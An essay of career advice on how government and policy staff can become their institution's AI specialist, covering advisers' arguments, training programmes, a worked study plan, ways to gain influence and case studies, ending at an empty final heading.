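# Becoming the AI expert inside your current government or policy job

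## What the advice says and why it might be right

AI governance is the laws, rules, standards and institutions that shape how people build and use AI. Some people work on it at dedicated AI governance organisations, which are think tanks, research institutes and advocacy groups focused mainly on the subject. Far more people hold ordinary government and policy jobs, in areas such as trade, energy or health, where AI is one of many subjects they handle. They can leave for a dedicated organisation, or they can stay in their job and become an inside specialist, their own institution's expert on AI. The idea that staying may do more good comes mainly from two sources of career advice, though neither makes the claim quite so strongly.

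### What the advisers recommend

*AI policy in the US government* gives the fullest statement of this advice. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on using their careers to do good, wrote this career review ahead of the November 2026 midterm elections. It generally recommends against taking a low-level civil service job as a first step towards influence on AI policy, because reaching a senior post usually takes a long time. But it says a civil service role "could be a good path to impact" for anyone who already has plenty of career capital from outside government (the knowledge, skills, contacts and credentials that make later jobs attainable) or is "already a relatively senior civil servant".

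That is a cautious endorsement. It doesn't compare the senior official's present post with a job at a think tank, and it leaves out the mid-career official with eight years' service and a modest grade, who is probably the most likely to be seeking this advice.

The other adviser, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, is a nonpartisan American nonprofit that places technology experts in Congress and federal agencies and runs the website Emerging Tech Policy Careers. Its *US Federal Agency Profiles* include a guide for people exploring AI policy careers in the executive branch. Its newsletter often addresses newcomers. For example, *How to make the most of your summer in DC* (Gordon, 2026) explains to interns how to turn a summer placement into a job. Two items in the newsletter from May 2026 are more relevant to people who already have jobs. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at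 the Federal Trade Commission, recommended specializing early in one area of AI, since many people have broad opinions about AI and few have done detailed work on any part of it. Kumar Garg of Renaissance Philanthropy complained that people in government think in terms of their portfolio, the issues they are responsible for, when they would do better to pick a change they want and pursue it. Both recommendations are about how to work, and a reader could follow them at a think tank as easily as in a ministry.

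For someone already working in government or policy, Chilson's advice is mostly consistent with 80,000 Hours' *Many AI policy careers won't matter*, though the two may seem to conflict because that February 2026 post tells readers to put career capital ahead of specialisation. The post's advice is aimed at entry-level jobs, where people first have to learn how policy gets made and who makes it. A civil servant or staffer with some years' experience already knows this but lacks AI expertise, so both pieces of advice support learning about AI.

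This is probably the best short case for specialising in AI within your current job, but it is an inference from what the advisers publish. Their agreement also shouldn't count for much, because 80,000 Hours sends its readers to Horizon's site for practical guidance.

### Whose jobs these are

The American executive branch employs about three million people. According to 80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape*, roughly 4,000 of them are political appointees, who are chosen by the administration and usually leave with it. Nearly all the rest are career staff who serve whichever party wins. They turn statutes and presidential orders into rules, grants, licences and enforcement. Their jobs are steadier than most in Washington, and the work rewards technical expertise and the ability to get things through a bureaucracy.

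In Congress, personal-office staff work for one senator or representative and cover a wide range of issues, often working 60 hours or more a week when Congress is sitting. Committee staff cover only what falls under their committee's jurisdiction and do more of the bill drafting. 80,000 Hours' *Congressional staffing* rates legislative jobs on committee staff, and on the staff of leaders such as the Speaker, as the best positions for having an impact. A committee aide may be able to make AI most of the job, while a personal-office aide will usually have to fit it around everything else the member cares about, and may lose the job at the next election.

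Policy analysts work in think tanks, at contractors such as RAND, or in bodies that support Congress, like the Congressional Research Service. Many of them have no power over AI, such as control of a budget, a rule, a licence or an export control, so they have to persuade somebody who does. 80,000 Hours counts distance from decision makers as the biggest drawback of think tank work. This weakens the argument for an analyst to become the AI expert in their current job, because doing so at a general think tank brings them no closer to decisions than moving to an AI think tank would.

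A British official with AI knowledge may get closer to the design of a policy than an American one of similar rank. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, interviewed for Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, pointed out that civil servants in parliamentary systems play a larger part in developing policy, while the American system leaves Congress to write the laws. But the British official also faces more competition from outside. Transformer notes that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology brings in people from industry on year-long secondments, and that the AI Security Institute, the government's AI testing body, has exemptions from civil service pay limits.

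### Four reasons to stay, and how well they hold

Politicians and senior officials cannot study every subject they decide on, so they rely on people they trust. 80,000 Hours concludes that even fairly junior people can make a big difference, because decision makers often defer to agency employees and congressional staff. Older research from Harvard's Belfer Center is consistent with this. It found that congressional offices used committee staff to evaluate technical information, reach outside experts and make decisions on legislation, and often consulted executive branch staff before drafting. These findings concern whom offices consult, but the career advisers give no figures on how often the answers changed a bill.

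The claim that juniors matter so much is also in some tension with the advice against junior civil service posts. The likely explanation is proximity to decision-makers. A junior aide on Capitol Hill works close to an elected member and, according to 80,000 Hours, can go from intern to an influential policy role in two or three years. A junior official in a department of tens of thousands has no such access. Deference is therefore a reason for congressional staff and senior officials to stay, but a much weaker one for anyone low in a large agency. Even for congressional staff and senior officials, knowledge is only part of what matters. 80,000 Hours stresses that policymakers turn to people they like as well as people who know the subject.

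The second reason is scarcity. Samuel Hammond, who directs AI policy at the Foundation for American Innovation, told Transformer that congressional staff increasingly come to him saying "my boss wants to do something on AI", with no further direction. These staffers have a job in Congress, a boss who wants action, and wide room to decide what to propose, while an outside expert may know far more about AI and have none of these. The workload is also growing. Transformer counted 1,346 AI bills in 48 state legislatures in 2026, and in June two members of the House released a draft federal framework of nearly 270 pages.

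The evidence for a gap in staffers' knowledge comes from people with an interest in the conclusion. Hammond's foundation runs a fellowship that trains mid-career staff in AI policy, and Kosar has argued since 2018 for reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which gave Congress technical advice from 1972 until its abolition in the 1990s. Nobody in the article tested what staffers know. Still, Congress's limited sources of independent technical advice support their claim. The old office produced some 750 reports in 23 years. Its nearest successor, a team in the Government Accountability Office, has grown from 49 people to more than 100 since 2019, and Kosar calls it "better than nothing". Company briefings meet much of the remaining need for advice. Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025 and Google $16.5 million, on all subjects, while Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million.

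Offices that lack AI knowledge may not want more of it. Kosar observes that Congress could fund as much in-house expertise as it liked and does not seem to want to. Some offices would presumably welcome an AI expert, but others have already decided what position to take. This evidence is also all about Congress, so an insider at the Department of Energy or a state insurance regulator would have to find out whether their own agency is equally short of people who understand AI.

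The third reason is that carrying out a policy is often harder than thinking of one. 80,000 Hours argues that getting details right, managing disputes between agencies and drafting language that holds up are frequently a bigger bottleneck than ideas, and that insiders have these skills. Its main example is the opioid epidemic. Congress passed major laws in 2016 and 2018, but they dealt mainly with prescriptions, and deaths kept rising through 2022 as illegally made fentanyl took over. The example only partly supports the argument, since the laws fell short largely because the threat shifted away from prescriptions, which is as much a failure of design as of execution.

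Chilson gives a better argument in Horizon's newsletter. He says engineers who are new to policy tend to treat a law like code that will run as written. In practice, enforcement officials, courts and company compliance officers each read it differently. He has met people proposing state AI laws who could not see why an attorney general would interpret "AI" differently from them. Someone who has spent years watching rules get applied is less likely to make that mistake, and that experience takes longer to acquire than the basics of AI.

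Still, 80,000 Hours also says that political appointees tend to have more impact than civil servants, because appointees set direction while civil servants implement existing rules. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that implementation is the bottleneck. Both may be true if setting direction matters more in the few cases where somebody can change it, and implementation matters more the rest of the time. Readers who give more weight to the rest of the time will find staying in their current job more attractive.

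The last reason is timing. A policy window is a short period when an issue gets attention and policy on it can change. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act about six weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and new meat safety laws four months after Upton Sinclair published *The Jungle* in 1906. 80,000 Hours concludes that people should build expertise and contacts early, because those who switch to an issue only once a window has opened may be too late. When COVID-19 broke out, long-time biosecurity specialists very quickly became trusted advisers.

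Federal agencies can take months even to reply to an applicant, and a security clearance takes anything from months to more than a year. If a window lasts weeks, only people already in government can use it from within. But the biosecurity specialists had spent years on their subject before anyone called, and an insider without that preparation would gain little from already being there. Specialising in place is also a bet on one institution, and 80,000 Hours advises people to stay flexible because nobody can be sure which institutions will matter in five years.

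### Export controls on Anthropic's models, June 2026

One such bet would have proved right suddenly in the summer of 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, administers the rules on which American goods and technology need an export licence. Until then, its work on AI had been almost entirely about chips. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), on June 12 the AI company Anthropic received a letter from Commerce ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it had withdrawn both models from everyone.

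Commerce did this without any new law. It did not publish its legal basis, but Rozenshtein thinks it most likely relied on the existing Export Administration Regulations. Under their "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The bureau can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement at once, without the usual public consultation. It had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Nobody had enforced export controls against access to an AI model before, and Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) also calls the step unprecedented.

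Hardly anyone could have planned a career move around the export controls on Anthropic's models, which lasted eighteen days, far less time than it takes to hire a federal employee. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) recounts that President Trump first delayed an order setting up voluntary reporting on advanced models, then signed a slimmer one that explicitly barred mandatory licensing, and that the export controls followed. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says the administration eased them on June 26. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reported that they had been lifted by June 30.

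It also called for an unusual mixture of knowledge. A model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up, fit the export rules fairly well as a piece of technology. But customers never receive the weights. They send queries to Anthropic's servers and get answers back, and export law has not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software in that form. A lawyer who knew only the chip cases could miss this distinction, and a machine learning researcher might never have heard of an "is informed" letter. The administration and Anthropic also disagreed about the technical facts. According to Rozenshtein, the administration said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards serious enough to make a cyber weapon work. Anthropic replied that the flaw was narrow and had exposed only minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could find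 too. An agency without its own experts would have had to rely on someone else's judgment about which account was right.

It is unclear whether any inside specialist had a say. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, an appointee, signed the letter, and Axios names David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, two Silicon Valley figures who had joined the administration, as key architects of its AI agenda. Rozenshtein mentions no career officials. The case is strong evidence that an existing government power can suddenly be applied to AI, but much weaker evidence that the staff who administer that power decide when to use it.

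Their chance may have come afterwards. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the June controls turned the administration's voluntary framework for advanced models into de facto licensing. In October, four months after the letter, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...* (Conner, 2026) noted that the government had still not published the framework, and that it was unclear which models it covered or whether companies could share models with foreign governments. Somebody has to settle such questions case by case, and in most licensing systems career staff do that work.

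## Choosing an AI specialism and learning it alongside the job

An official who stays in their current job still has to choose what to become expert in, because AI is too large a subject to learn in spare hours. It makes sense to start by listing the institution's powers over AI and working out which AI questions bear on each. The official can then check whether a colleague already covers those questions, and pick one small enough to master.

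### From the institution's powers to a niche

What an agency can do is mostly set out in its founding statute, its list of rules in progress and its budget request. A committee aide would look at the committee's jurisdiction and the reports that accompany spending bills. Few of these documents will mention AI, so the official has to work out how AI bears on them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Quarterly Update Q2 2026* (2026) describes several such connections. The General Services Administration proposed new contract terms for AI that agencies buy through the government's largest commercial marketplace. House appropriators urged the Labor Department's training arm to expand apprenticeships in the trades that build AI infrastructure. A contracts officer could have specialised in the first question, or an apprenticeship analyst in the second, without changing jobs.

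Checking with colleagues takes an afternoon and may prevent a quarrel over who covers what. A colleague who already covers the subject probably doesn't cover all of it. Kumar Garg, interviewed in the Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Launchpad* (2026), says donors often ask him to find the "white space" where nobody is working, and that the sad joke is "it's all white space". In his experience, a close look at any big problem reveals important parts that nobody is covering. Garg has every reason to encourage people, but an official can test his claim by asking the colleague which questions they have had to leave alone.

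The next step is to narrow the topic. "AI and energy" is too broad, since it is a whole field with its own conferences. A usable niche is a question that somebody in the institution will have to decide, and on which one person can read most of the serious work in a few months. Zwetsloot asks new arrivals in Washington what they want to be different two years from now, because otherwise they can spend that time responding to whatever comes in. His question also works well for testing a niche. If knowing more about it could not change any decision in the next two years, the niche is not useful for the official's job.

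The specialism should also stay useful after the news that prompted it has passed. In the June dispute over Anthropic's models, a licensing officer who had studied what counts as an export would have been more useful than one who knew only the limits on chips.

### Going deep early

Neil Chilson, the former Federal Trade Commission technologist, advises newcomers to AI policy to specialise early, though in most other policy fields he would tell them to start as generalists. He reasons that AI changes so fast and affects so many subjects that anyone who stays will have to learn several areas anyway, and early detailed work shows they can. He concedes that expertise in one area may not transfer to another. His own job is broad, ranging from federal preemption of state laws to how municipal privacy law applies to AI, and he describes it as "a lot of triage". Specialising may therefore help more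 with getting noticed than with doing a senior job.

80,000 Hours meant its caution about specialising early for beginners, who also have more to lose from a bad choice. A graduate who spends three years on one AI question loses most of the benefit of those years if interest in it fades. An established official who picks badly loses some evenings but keeps their grade, contacts and original subject. An energy analyst who adds data centres, for example, changes only one of their specialisms and is still an energy analyst if data centres stop mattering.

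This argument is probably weakest for personal-office aides in Congress, who may need views on children's chatbots and chip exports in the same week. They need a working knowledge of the whole area first, and can then study in depth the one question their member cares about most.

### How much technical knowledge is enough

Transformer sets a sensible standard for congressional staff, who need enough AI literacy to know "which questions to ask, which answers to distrust", and when a claim that sounds neutral has politics behind it. They can meet it without being able to build a model. Chilson calls the skill translation, by which he means explaining a technical problem in terms that will persuade people to adopt a solution. He thinks people learn it mainly from experience.

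One of Chilson's examples shows how little technical knowledge this work can require. A Florida bill would have banned data centres within five miles of schools or residential areas. Chilson had Anthropic's Claude map the places where building would still be legal, and there were none. The drafters had written a statewide ban, perhaps without knowing it. Someone had to think of checking, but didn't need to know about neural networks to do it.

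Much of the technical knowledge needed to specialise in government's own use of AI is about measurement. The Imperial Policy Forum's *From Theory to Practice* reports that British government evaluators advised senior civil servants on the Forum's AI fellowship to record how long a task takes, and how often it goes wrong, before bringing in an AI tool. They also advised asking staff how long the task took last week, because people are worse at estimating how much time a tool has saved them. An official who insisted on both would improve many pilot projects. Specialists who have to judge whether a model is dangerous need much more technical knowledge, or at least need to know which outside tester to call.

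Judging by the length of two existing courses, 20 to 60 hours seems reasonable for learning the basics of AI, before any work on a specialism. GovAI, a research nonprofit, runs a programme for American policy staff that takes about 60 hours. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Super Intelligence Policy Fellowship* takes 16 to 24 hours plus a weekend retreat, and requires no technical background.

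### Can anyone become a leading expert in 12 months?

Some people in AI policy go further and say they have watched newcomers go from knowing very little to being a top expert in some niche within 12 months. Chilson comes close to this when he says that someone with good policy instincts could get there "pretty quickly", because there are so many issues and nobody has had time to stake a claim. They have a point, since nobody has more than two years' head start on a question that is two years old. But the claim is based on memories of people who succeeded, and doesn't account for those who worked as hard and failed. It may also not take much to be a "top expert" on a question that hardly anyone has studied.

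Zwetsloot gives the example of Thomas Hochman, who came into AI and energy policy straight from college and soon had a big influence. Hochman now directs energy and infrastructure work at the Foundation for American Innovation, and his employer says his work contributed to a bipartisan bill on permits. But he works on the subject for a living. At 40 hours a week, a full-time specialist spends 1,920 hours on a subject in 48 weeks, while an official who studies for five hours a week spends 240, an eighth as much.

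So the 12-month claim is a poor basis for planning from inside an existing job, unless a manager allows time for the niche during working hours. After a year of part-time study, a realistic aim is to understand the question better than anyone else in the building, which may be all the institution needs. The knowledge will also need updating. At their final session, Imperial's fellows heard how far AI reasoning models had advanced during their nine-month course.

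### Programmes for people in post

Several programmes fit around a full-time job. GovAI's best suits an ordinary official or staffer who wants to learn about AI policy in general. It takes executive branch staff, congressional staff and think tank researchers at a range of seniority, including people who don't yet work on AI. The Foundation for American Innovation's fellowship is for conservatives in Washington, and appears to be a renamed version of its *Conservative AI Policy Fellowship*. The foundation, Horizon and the Center for a New American Security (a think tank) jointly run the AI Policy Leadership Network for more senior people. Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on AI* (2026) brings House and Senate staff to the university's campus in California.

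Horizon's Career Accelerator is a less obvious choice for someone who wants to stay in their current job, because most of its support helps people find a new one. It offers participants mentors, help with applications and introductions to hiring managers (Horizon, 2026). But it is open to experienced policy professionals who want to shift their focus to AI, and its grants can pay for courses.

Senior managers have two further options. The Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit, trains federal senior executives and staff at GS-15, the top grade of the ordinary pay scale, as well as their state and local counterparts. Its course mainly covers using AI well inside an agency, which is only part of AI governance. In Britain, the fellowship at Imperial College London pairs each senior civil servant with an academic mentor for a research project. The Imperial Policy Forum's *Empowering civil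 service leaders to harness AI’s potential* (2025) says that year's 20 fellows came from 16 departments, and some projects covered energy resilience and cybersecurity.

| Programme | Time | Cost and backing | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI policy programme | 12 weeks, 5 hours a week, with evening sessions | Free | Autumn round finishing; applications closed |
| Foundation for American Innovation fellowship | 8 weeks, 2–3 hours a week, plus a weekend | Free, with a $1,500 stipend | Winter 2027 applications closed |
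| AI Policy Leadership Network | Private dinners and a trip to San Francisco | Three nonprofits organise it | First group of almost 40 began in the first half of 2026 |
| Stanford HAI boot camp | 3 days | Stanford hosts it | 2026 dates were August 10–12 |
| Horizon Career Accelerator | 9 months, usually under 2 hours a week, plus optional training | Grants of up to $100,000 | Runs to May 2027; applications closed in June |
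| Partnership for Public Service course | Six 3-hour sessions over 4 months | Free; Microsoft and Google.org support it | Autumn round ends December 10 |
| Imperial Policy Forum fellowship | 9 months, with four sessions in person | Imperial College runs it | 2026 applications opened as the 2025 round ended |

Anyone outside these groups, or too late for this year's deadlines, could begin with the Frontier AI Governance Course from the AI safety trainer BlueDot Impact. In *Want to upskill in AI policy?*, 80,000 Hours lists it first among the courses. Government staff will have to check the ethics rules before accepting a stipend, a trip or even a dinner.

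There is little evidence that the programmes work. The Partnership for Public Service has the most. According to *Partnership program helps leaders at all levels of government advance AI expertise*, it has trained more than 600 leaders in 11 rounds, and an average of 90% of graduates believe the course made them better leaders. That figure is about leadership, comes from people who had just given up their time for the course, and has no comparison group. One graduate at the Internal Revenue Service later wrote agency-wide policies for governing AI and set up an advisory council. An inside specialist would hope for this kind of result, but it is a single example chosen by the Partnership.

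The other figures mostly count participants. The Foundation for American Innovation lists 38 fellows from its first two rounds, 15 of whom work in Congress, including three on the Senate Commerce Committee staff. The list doesn't give their previous jobs, so it can't show what the fellowship changed. LegiStorm's *Stanford's AI boot camp continues to welcome congressional staffers* counted 24 staffers at the boot camp in 2022, 32 in 2023 and 27 in 2024, a small share of the people who work in Congress. Horizon's job advertisement *Program Director, Career Accelerator* reports almost 350 applications for the first round and 28 admissions, or about 8%. The number of applications is good evidence of demand, and the low admission rate is a reason not to build a study plan around getting in.

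With so little information available, an official may do best to choose a programme by its syllabus and its other participants. GovAI's has the further advantage that completing it is some evidence of having learned something, since participants who want to put it on their résumé must attend at least nine of the 12 sessions, write a short memo or op-ed and pass an interview-based exam.

### A worked example: 130 hours on data centres

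In this invented example, an analyst works for a state energy regulator that approves electricity rates and sets the terms on which large customers connect to the grid. A colleague forecasts total demand but takes the utilities' figures for data centres as given. The analyst therefore picks a narrow question: how far should the regulator trust those figures, and who should pay for new power lines if the data centres are never built? The analyst plans to spend five hours a week on it for 26 weeks, or 130 hours in total.

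The analyst spends the first eight weeks, or 40 hours, on AI basics. They learn how training a model differs from running it for users, why either might need more or less electricity in future, and what the chips do. GovAI's syllabus covers energy, chips and data centres, so it could replace this stage, but it would take 20 hours longer.

The analyst spends the next ten weeks, or 50 hours, on the niche. One starting point is *Grid Policy for the AI Demand Surge*, a paper by Sam Roland and Daniel King, summarised in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Quarterly Update Q1 2026* (2026). They argue that the American grid will not be able to meet demand from data centres, and that slow permitting will push new projects to get power from outside the grid. Their foundation wants more building, so the analyst should also read groups that speak for household customers, who may end up paying.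 Roland and King have been helping Wisconsin legislators with a bill on how to divide the costs of very large users, so Wisconsin is worth following. But most of the 50 hours should go on the utilities' filings in the analyst's own state, because the regulator's decisions will depend on them and few national experts will have read them.

The last eight weeks, or 40 hours, are for writing two memos and talking to experts. Twelve hours for each memo leaves 16 for the experts, enough for eight one-hour conversations with an hour's preparation each. One memo could summarise a think tank report and respond to it, an exercise 80,000 Hours recommends. The other should advise the commissioners on a real case, for example by listing what a utility ought to prove before customers pay for a new line.

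The plan's main weakness is that writing starts so late. Zwetsloot often meets people, especially academics, who put off policy work until they understand their subject a little better. He tells them that it is very hard to know from the outside what they need to learn. An analyst who writes nothing until week 19 could discover only then that the commissioners care about a different question. An analyst who drafted a rough memo around week 10 and showed it to the colleague who does the forecasts would find this out while there was still time to change the reading.

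## Gaining influence as the office's AI expert

An official who has learned about AI still needs to get colleagues to use that knowledge. 80,000 Hours says people become much more influential once they are in a job, by commenting on draft reports, contributing during comment periods, joining internal working groups and getting into meetings with powerful people. In time, it says, colleagues come to see them as worth consulting and bring them into bigger decisions. It gives no examples, and how much of this an official can do depends on the job.

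### Memos, drafts and meetings

A memo is most useful just before its reader has to decide something. Suppose the state energy analyst with 130 hours to spend on data centres learns that the commissioners will rule in March on a new power line. In January, the analyst could send them a single page setting out the decision, the realistic options, the analyst's preferred option and the evidence that would change that preference. A general briefing on AI and electricity would help them very little. The analyst should also find out who drafts the commissioners' order, because that person may read the page more closely than the commissioners.

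Commenting on other people's drafts takes less time. Authors tend to welcome a comment that fixes a sentence, such as a better range for a forecast that assumes every announced data centre gets built. Officials can do similar work when their agency invites public comments on a proposed rule. Somebody has to read and summarise the submissions about AI, and they can offer to do it, since few colleagues will compete for the job. Sending a personal comment to their own agency would be awkward.

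Working groups give junior staff a reason to talk to senior people in other offices. A member who offers to write the first draft probably affects the result more than those who only attend. Contacts in the legal and procurement offices are especially useful, because they often hear about a decision while it is still open. 80,000 Hours notes that people settle many decisions in informal conversations, so an expert who waits for a formal request may be too late.

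A supportive boss may matter as much as any of this. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) draws on interviews with current and former technologists from eight agencies. Several who had expanded pilot projects stressed that a supervisor had explicitly allowed them to experiment. White House directives under both Biden and Trump also gave them cover. But these people had succeeded, so the interviews can't show how many others had a supportive boss and failed.

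### Formal duties in a federal agency

American agency staff can also seek an official AI role. The current rules come from the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees agencies' budgets and regulations. In *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, its director, Russell Vought (2025), told every agency to have a chief AI officer. The officer advises the agency's head on AI and oversees how the agency manages the risks of its own AI systems. In the largest agencies, the officer must be a senior executive or equivalent. Elsewhere, the officer must be at least a GS-14, one grade below the top of the ordinary pay scale. Agencies can give the job to an existing official, such as the chief information officer, if that person has significant AI expertise.

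Most readers of career advice are too junior for that post, but the largest agencies must also have an AI governance board. The deputy secretary or an equivalent official chairs it, and its members must include people from offices such as budget, legal counsel, privacy and civil rights. Procurement staff and officials who run programmes join when relevant. A privacy lawyer who understands AI is therefore a plausible choice to represent the privacy office, even without "AI" in their job title.

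Writing AI impact assessments is a smaller duty that may give more influence. Vought's memo has stricter rules for "high-impact" AI, systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Before an agency deploys one, it must test the system and complete an impact assessment covering its purpose, expected benefits, data and possible harms. The chief AI officer can waive these requirements, but only with a written justification and a report to the Office of Management and Budget. Brookings found that agencies listed 445 high-impact uses in 2025, and that more than 85% of those already deployed lacked some of the required risk information. Someone who offers to write the missing assessments would have a say on systems already in use, and could raise problems with future ones before launch.

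However, these duties mostly concern the government's own use of AI. The memo excludes national security systems and rules for AI outside government. A specialist in export licences or electricity rates would have to gain influence through the office that handles those subjects, and a seat on the AI board might only take up their time.

Another option is a detail, a temporary assignment to another office. Under the policy of HHS, the federal health department, employees on detail keep their official post, pay and benefits, and return when the detail ends. This makes a detail a low-risk way to try full-time AI work, if the home office agrees to release them. Government Executive (2024) reports that agencies must hold a competition before detailing anyone to a higher-graded post for more than 120 days. Agencies can detail senior executives for at most 120 days at a time but can renew the assignment,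 according to the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations.

Individual agencies add their own conditions. The General Services Administration's *Detail of Employees* (2025) generally requires a written agreement covering matters such as supervision and costs. Extensions beyond 240 days need separate consideration. For details to Congress, the agency will nominate only full-time staff in the Washington area at GS-14 or above, which rules out most junior staff.

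### Elham Tabassi at NIST

The best-documented American example of this kind of career is that of Elham Tabassi at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops technical standards. According to TIME's *Elham Tabassi*, she moved to the United States for graduate study in 1994 and joined NIST five years later, working on machine learning and computer vision. She was the principal architect of a method for measuring the quality of fingerprint images. The method became an international standard, and the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security have used it.

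Tabassi led the creation of NIST's AI Innovation Lab in 2018, according to Brookings, which she joined after more than 25 years in the civil service under administrations of both parties. She was also lead author of the AI Risk Management Framework, NIST's guidance on identifying and reducing the risks of AI systems, published in January 2023 (NIST, 2023). When the Biden administration later asked NIST to set testing parameters for generative AI, she led the work. Bajak's *Insider Q&A* reports that she had a small team and tight deadlines, but could build on a framework that had gone through months of study and extensive public comment.

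Her AI work grew out of her old job. Measuring fingerprint quality and writing guidance on AI risk both involve getting many organisations to accept a common way of assessing a technology. The framework's effect is harder to judge. Brookings calls it widely adopted and NIST says organisations have praised it widely, but both have employed her, and neither statement shows what companies did differently. The framework also came out about 24 years after she joined NIST. Her career is good evidence that an insider can write an important document on AI, but not that an ordinary official could do so quickly.

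### From a personal office to a committee

Personal-office aides in Congress have no AI board to join, but they can start with AI questions in the issues they already cover. A health aide could draft a hearing question about how insurers use AI to review claims, or suggest an amendment to a bill the member already supports. The member can use either right away, and colleagues will start to see the aide as the person who handles AI.

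80,000 Hours describes a common path in which an aide works on the personal staff of a member who is active on AI, then moves to a committee. Choosing a committee takes some research. The House Judiciary subcommittee with "Artificial Intelligence" in its name deals mostly with copyright and patents, while the House Science Committee has jurisdiction over NIST. The appropriations committees control research funding and agency budgets, and 80,000 Hours thinks people underrate their importance for AI. Committee jobs are more competitive than personal staff jobs, so an aide may do better to build a record on one bill before applying.

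### Postings in the British civil service

British civil servants commonly advance by moving between posts, and Ollie Ilott came to AI this way. According to his official biography, *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*, he worked on Brexit from 2017 to 2020, led strategy for the Cabinet Office's COVID Taskforce, and ran the domestic affairs team in the prime minister's private office. He then became a founding director of the AI Security Institute and, in August 2025, interim director general for AI. A year later, Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported that he would lead a taskforce in the new Office for Prime Minister and Cabinet.

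The biography mentions no AI work before the institute. Ilott seems to have been a trusted official with experience of urgent problems who learned about AI on the job. So for British officials, a posting close to ministers may be more useful than another year of study, at least when the government is setting up something new.

Nate Burnikell took a similar route from a more junior start. According to his biography, *Nate Burnikell*, he entered the civil service through an internship for students from poorer backgrounds, then joined the Fast Stream, its graduate scheme. After working on COVID, supply chains and Ukrainian refugees, he became head of safety at the Foundation Model Taskforce, which turned into the institute in 2023. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported his appointment as chief strategy officer. The directorship went to Henry de Zoete,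 a startup founder and longtime government adviser. By the end of November, the two had written directly to the prime minister in de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*.

Secondments, the British equivalent of details, are another way to move. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, served as the institute's interim director and then returned to GCHQ.

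But responsibility for AI can also move to another department without the specialist. In July 2026 the government announced it would scrap the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026) reported that AI policy would go to the Cabinet Office. The Institute for Government, a think tank, warned that moving responsibilities around would create more uncertainty and a loss of focus. A specialist can prepare by maintaining contacts in the Cabinet Office and keeping a short record of past work for a new boss.

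### How it goes wrong

Some AI titles bring little authority. Of the 25 agencies in GovCIO's *Who's in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies* in October 2026, six had an unknown chief AI officer and seven had only an acting one. ("SI" is "super intelligence", the term that President Trump ordered agencies in September to use instead of "AI".) Several of the other chief AI officers also ran their agency's entire IT operation. Vacancies can help deputies, and at the Labor Department Mangala Kuppa rose from deputy chief AI officer to the top AI job. But an AI officer who keeps hearing about new AI systems after the contract is signed has little influence. Before accepting such a post, an official should get a written list of the documents that need their approval and an agreed share of working time for the role.

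AI roles can also drift from governing AI to buying office software. The White House's *AI Memo Fact Sheet* (2025) says chief AI officers will be "change agents and AI advocates", although Vought's memo still gives them risk duties. If a month passes with vendor demonstrations but no decision about risk, the role has probably drifted. One remedy is to write a governance task, such as the overdue impact assessments, into the year's objectives. Another is to govern AI through the purchases. Contractors helped build 72% of the deployed uses for which Brookings had information on who built them, so contract terms on testing and data matter a good deal. Vought's memo recommends terms that stop vendors from training commercial products on government data without permission.

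In a small office, a wide portfolio can leave no time for AI. If a month passes without any work on the chosen question, more willpower is unlikely to help. The specialist will have to ask the manager which task to drop, and should cite a pending AI decision as the reason. If the manager won't drop anything, a detail or a committee job may be the only way to get the time.

Busy staff are also tempted to rely on companies for their facts. Company briefings inevitably carry messages that suit the company, as Transformer points out. Meta, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $48.5 million on lobbying in 2025, on all subjects, which is more than the old Office of Technology Assessment cost in a year (about $45 million in today's money). Companies often know the most, so refusing their briefings would be a mistake. But if every fact in a memo comes from one company, or the author can't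 give the other side's best reply, they should put the claims to a competitor, a critic and the Government Accountability Office's technology team. Kosar thinks legislators need a broker who can explain "what they're not being told", and an inside specialist could do this for a single office.

A specialist known for one AI question will soon be asked about all the others, and answering them is flattering. Never saying "I don't know" is a warning sign. 80,000 Hours worries about officials who imply, even by accident, that somebody is managing the risks when nobody is, and an overconfident adviser could easily do this. It helps to date each judgement, state how confident it is, and keep a list of people to call about questions outside the specialist's area. Mistakes need correcting in writing, since people may still be sharing the original memo.

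Political damage may be the hardest to undo. 80,000 Hours warns that tying AI safety to one ideological camp makes it easier for opponents to dismiss. Possible warning signs are that only one party's offices still return an adviser's calls, or that a proposal has picked up one party's slogans. Career officials can describe AI problems in terms of their agency's legal duties, which don't change with the administration. Congressional aides work for one party and can't be neutral, but they can look for a co-sponsor from the other. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released their draft AI framework together.

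### Rules on writing, politics and travel

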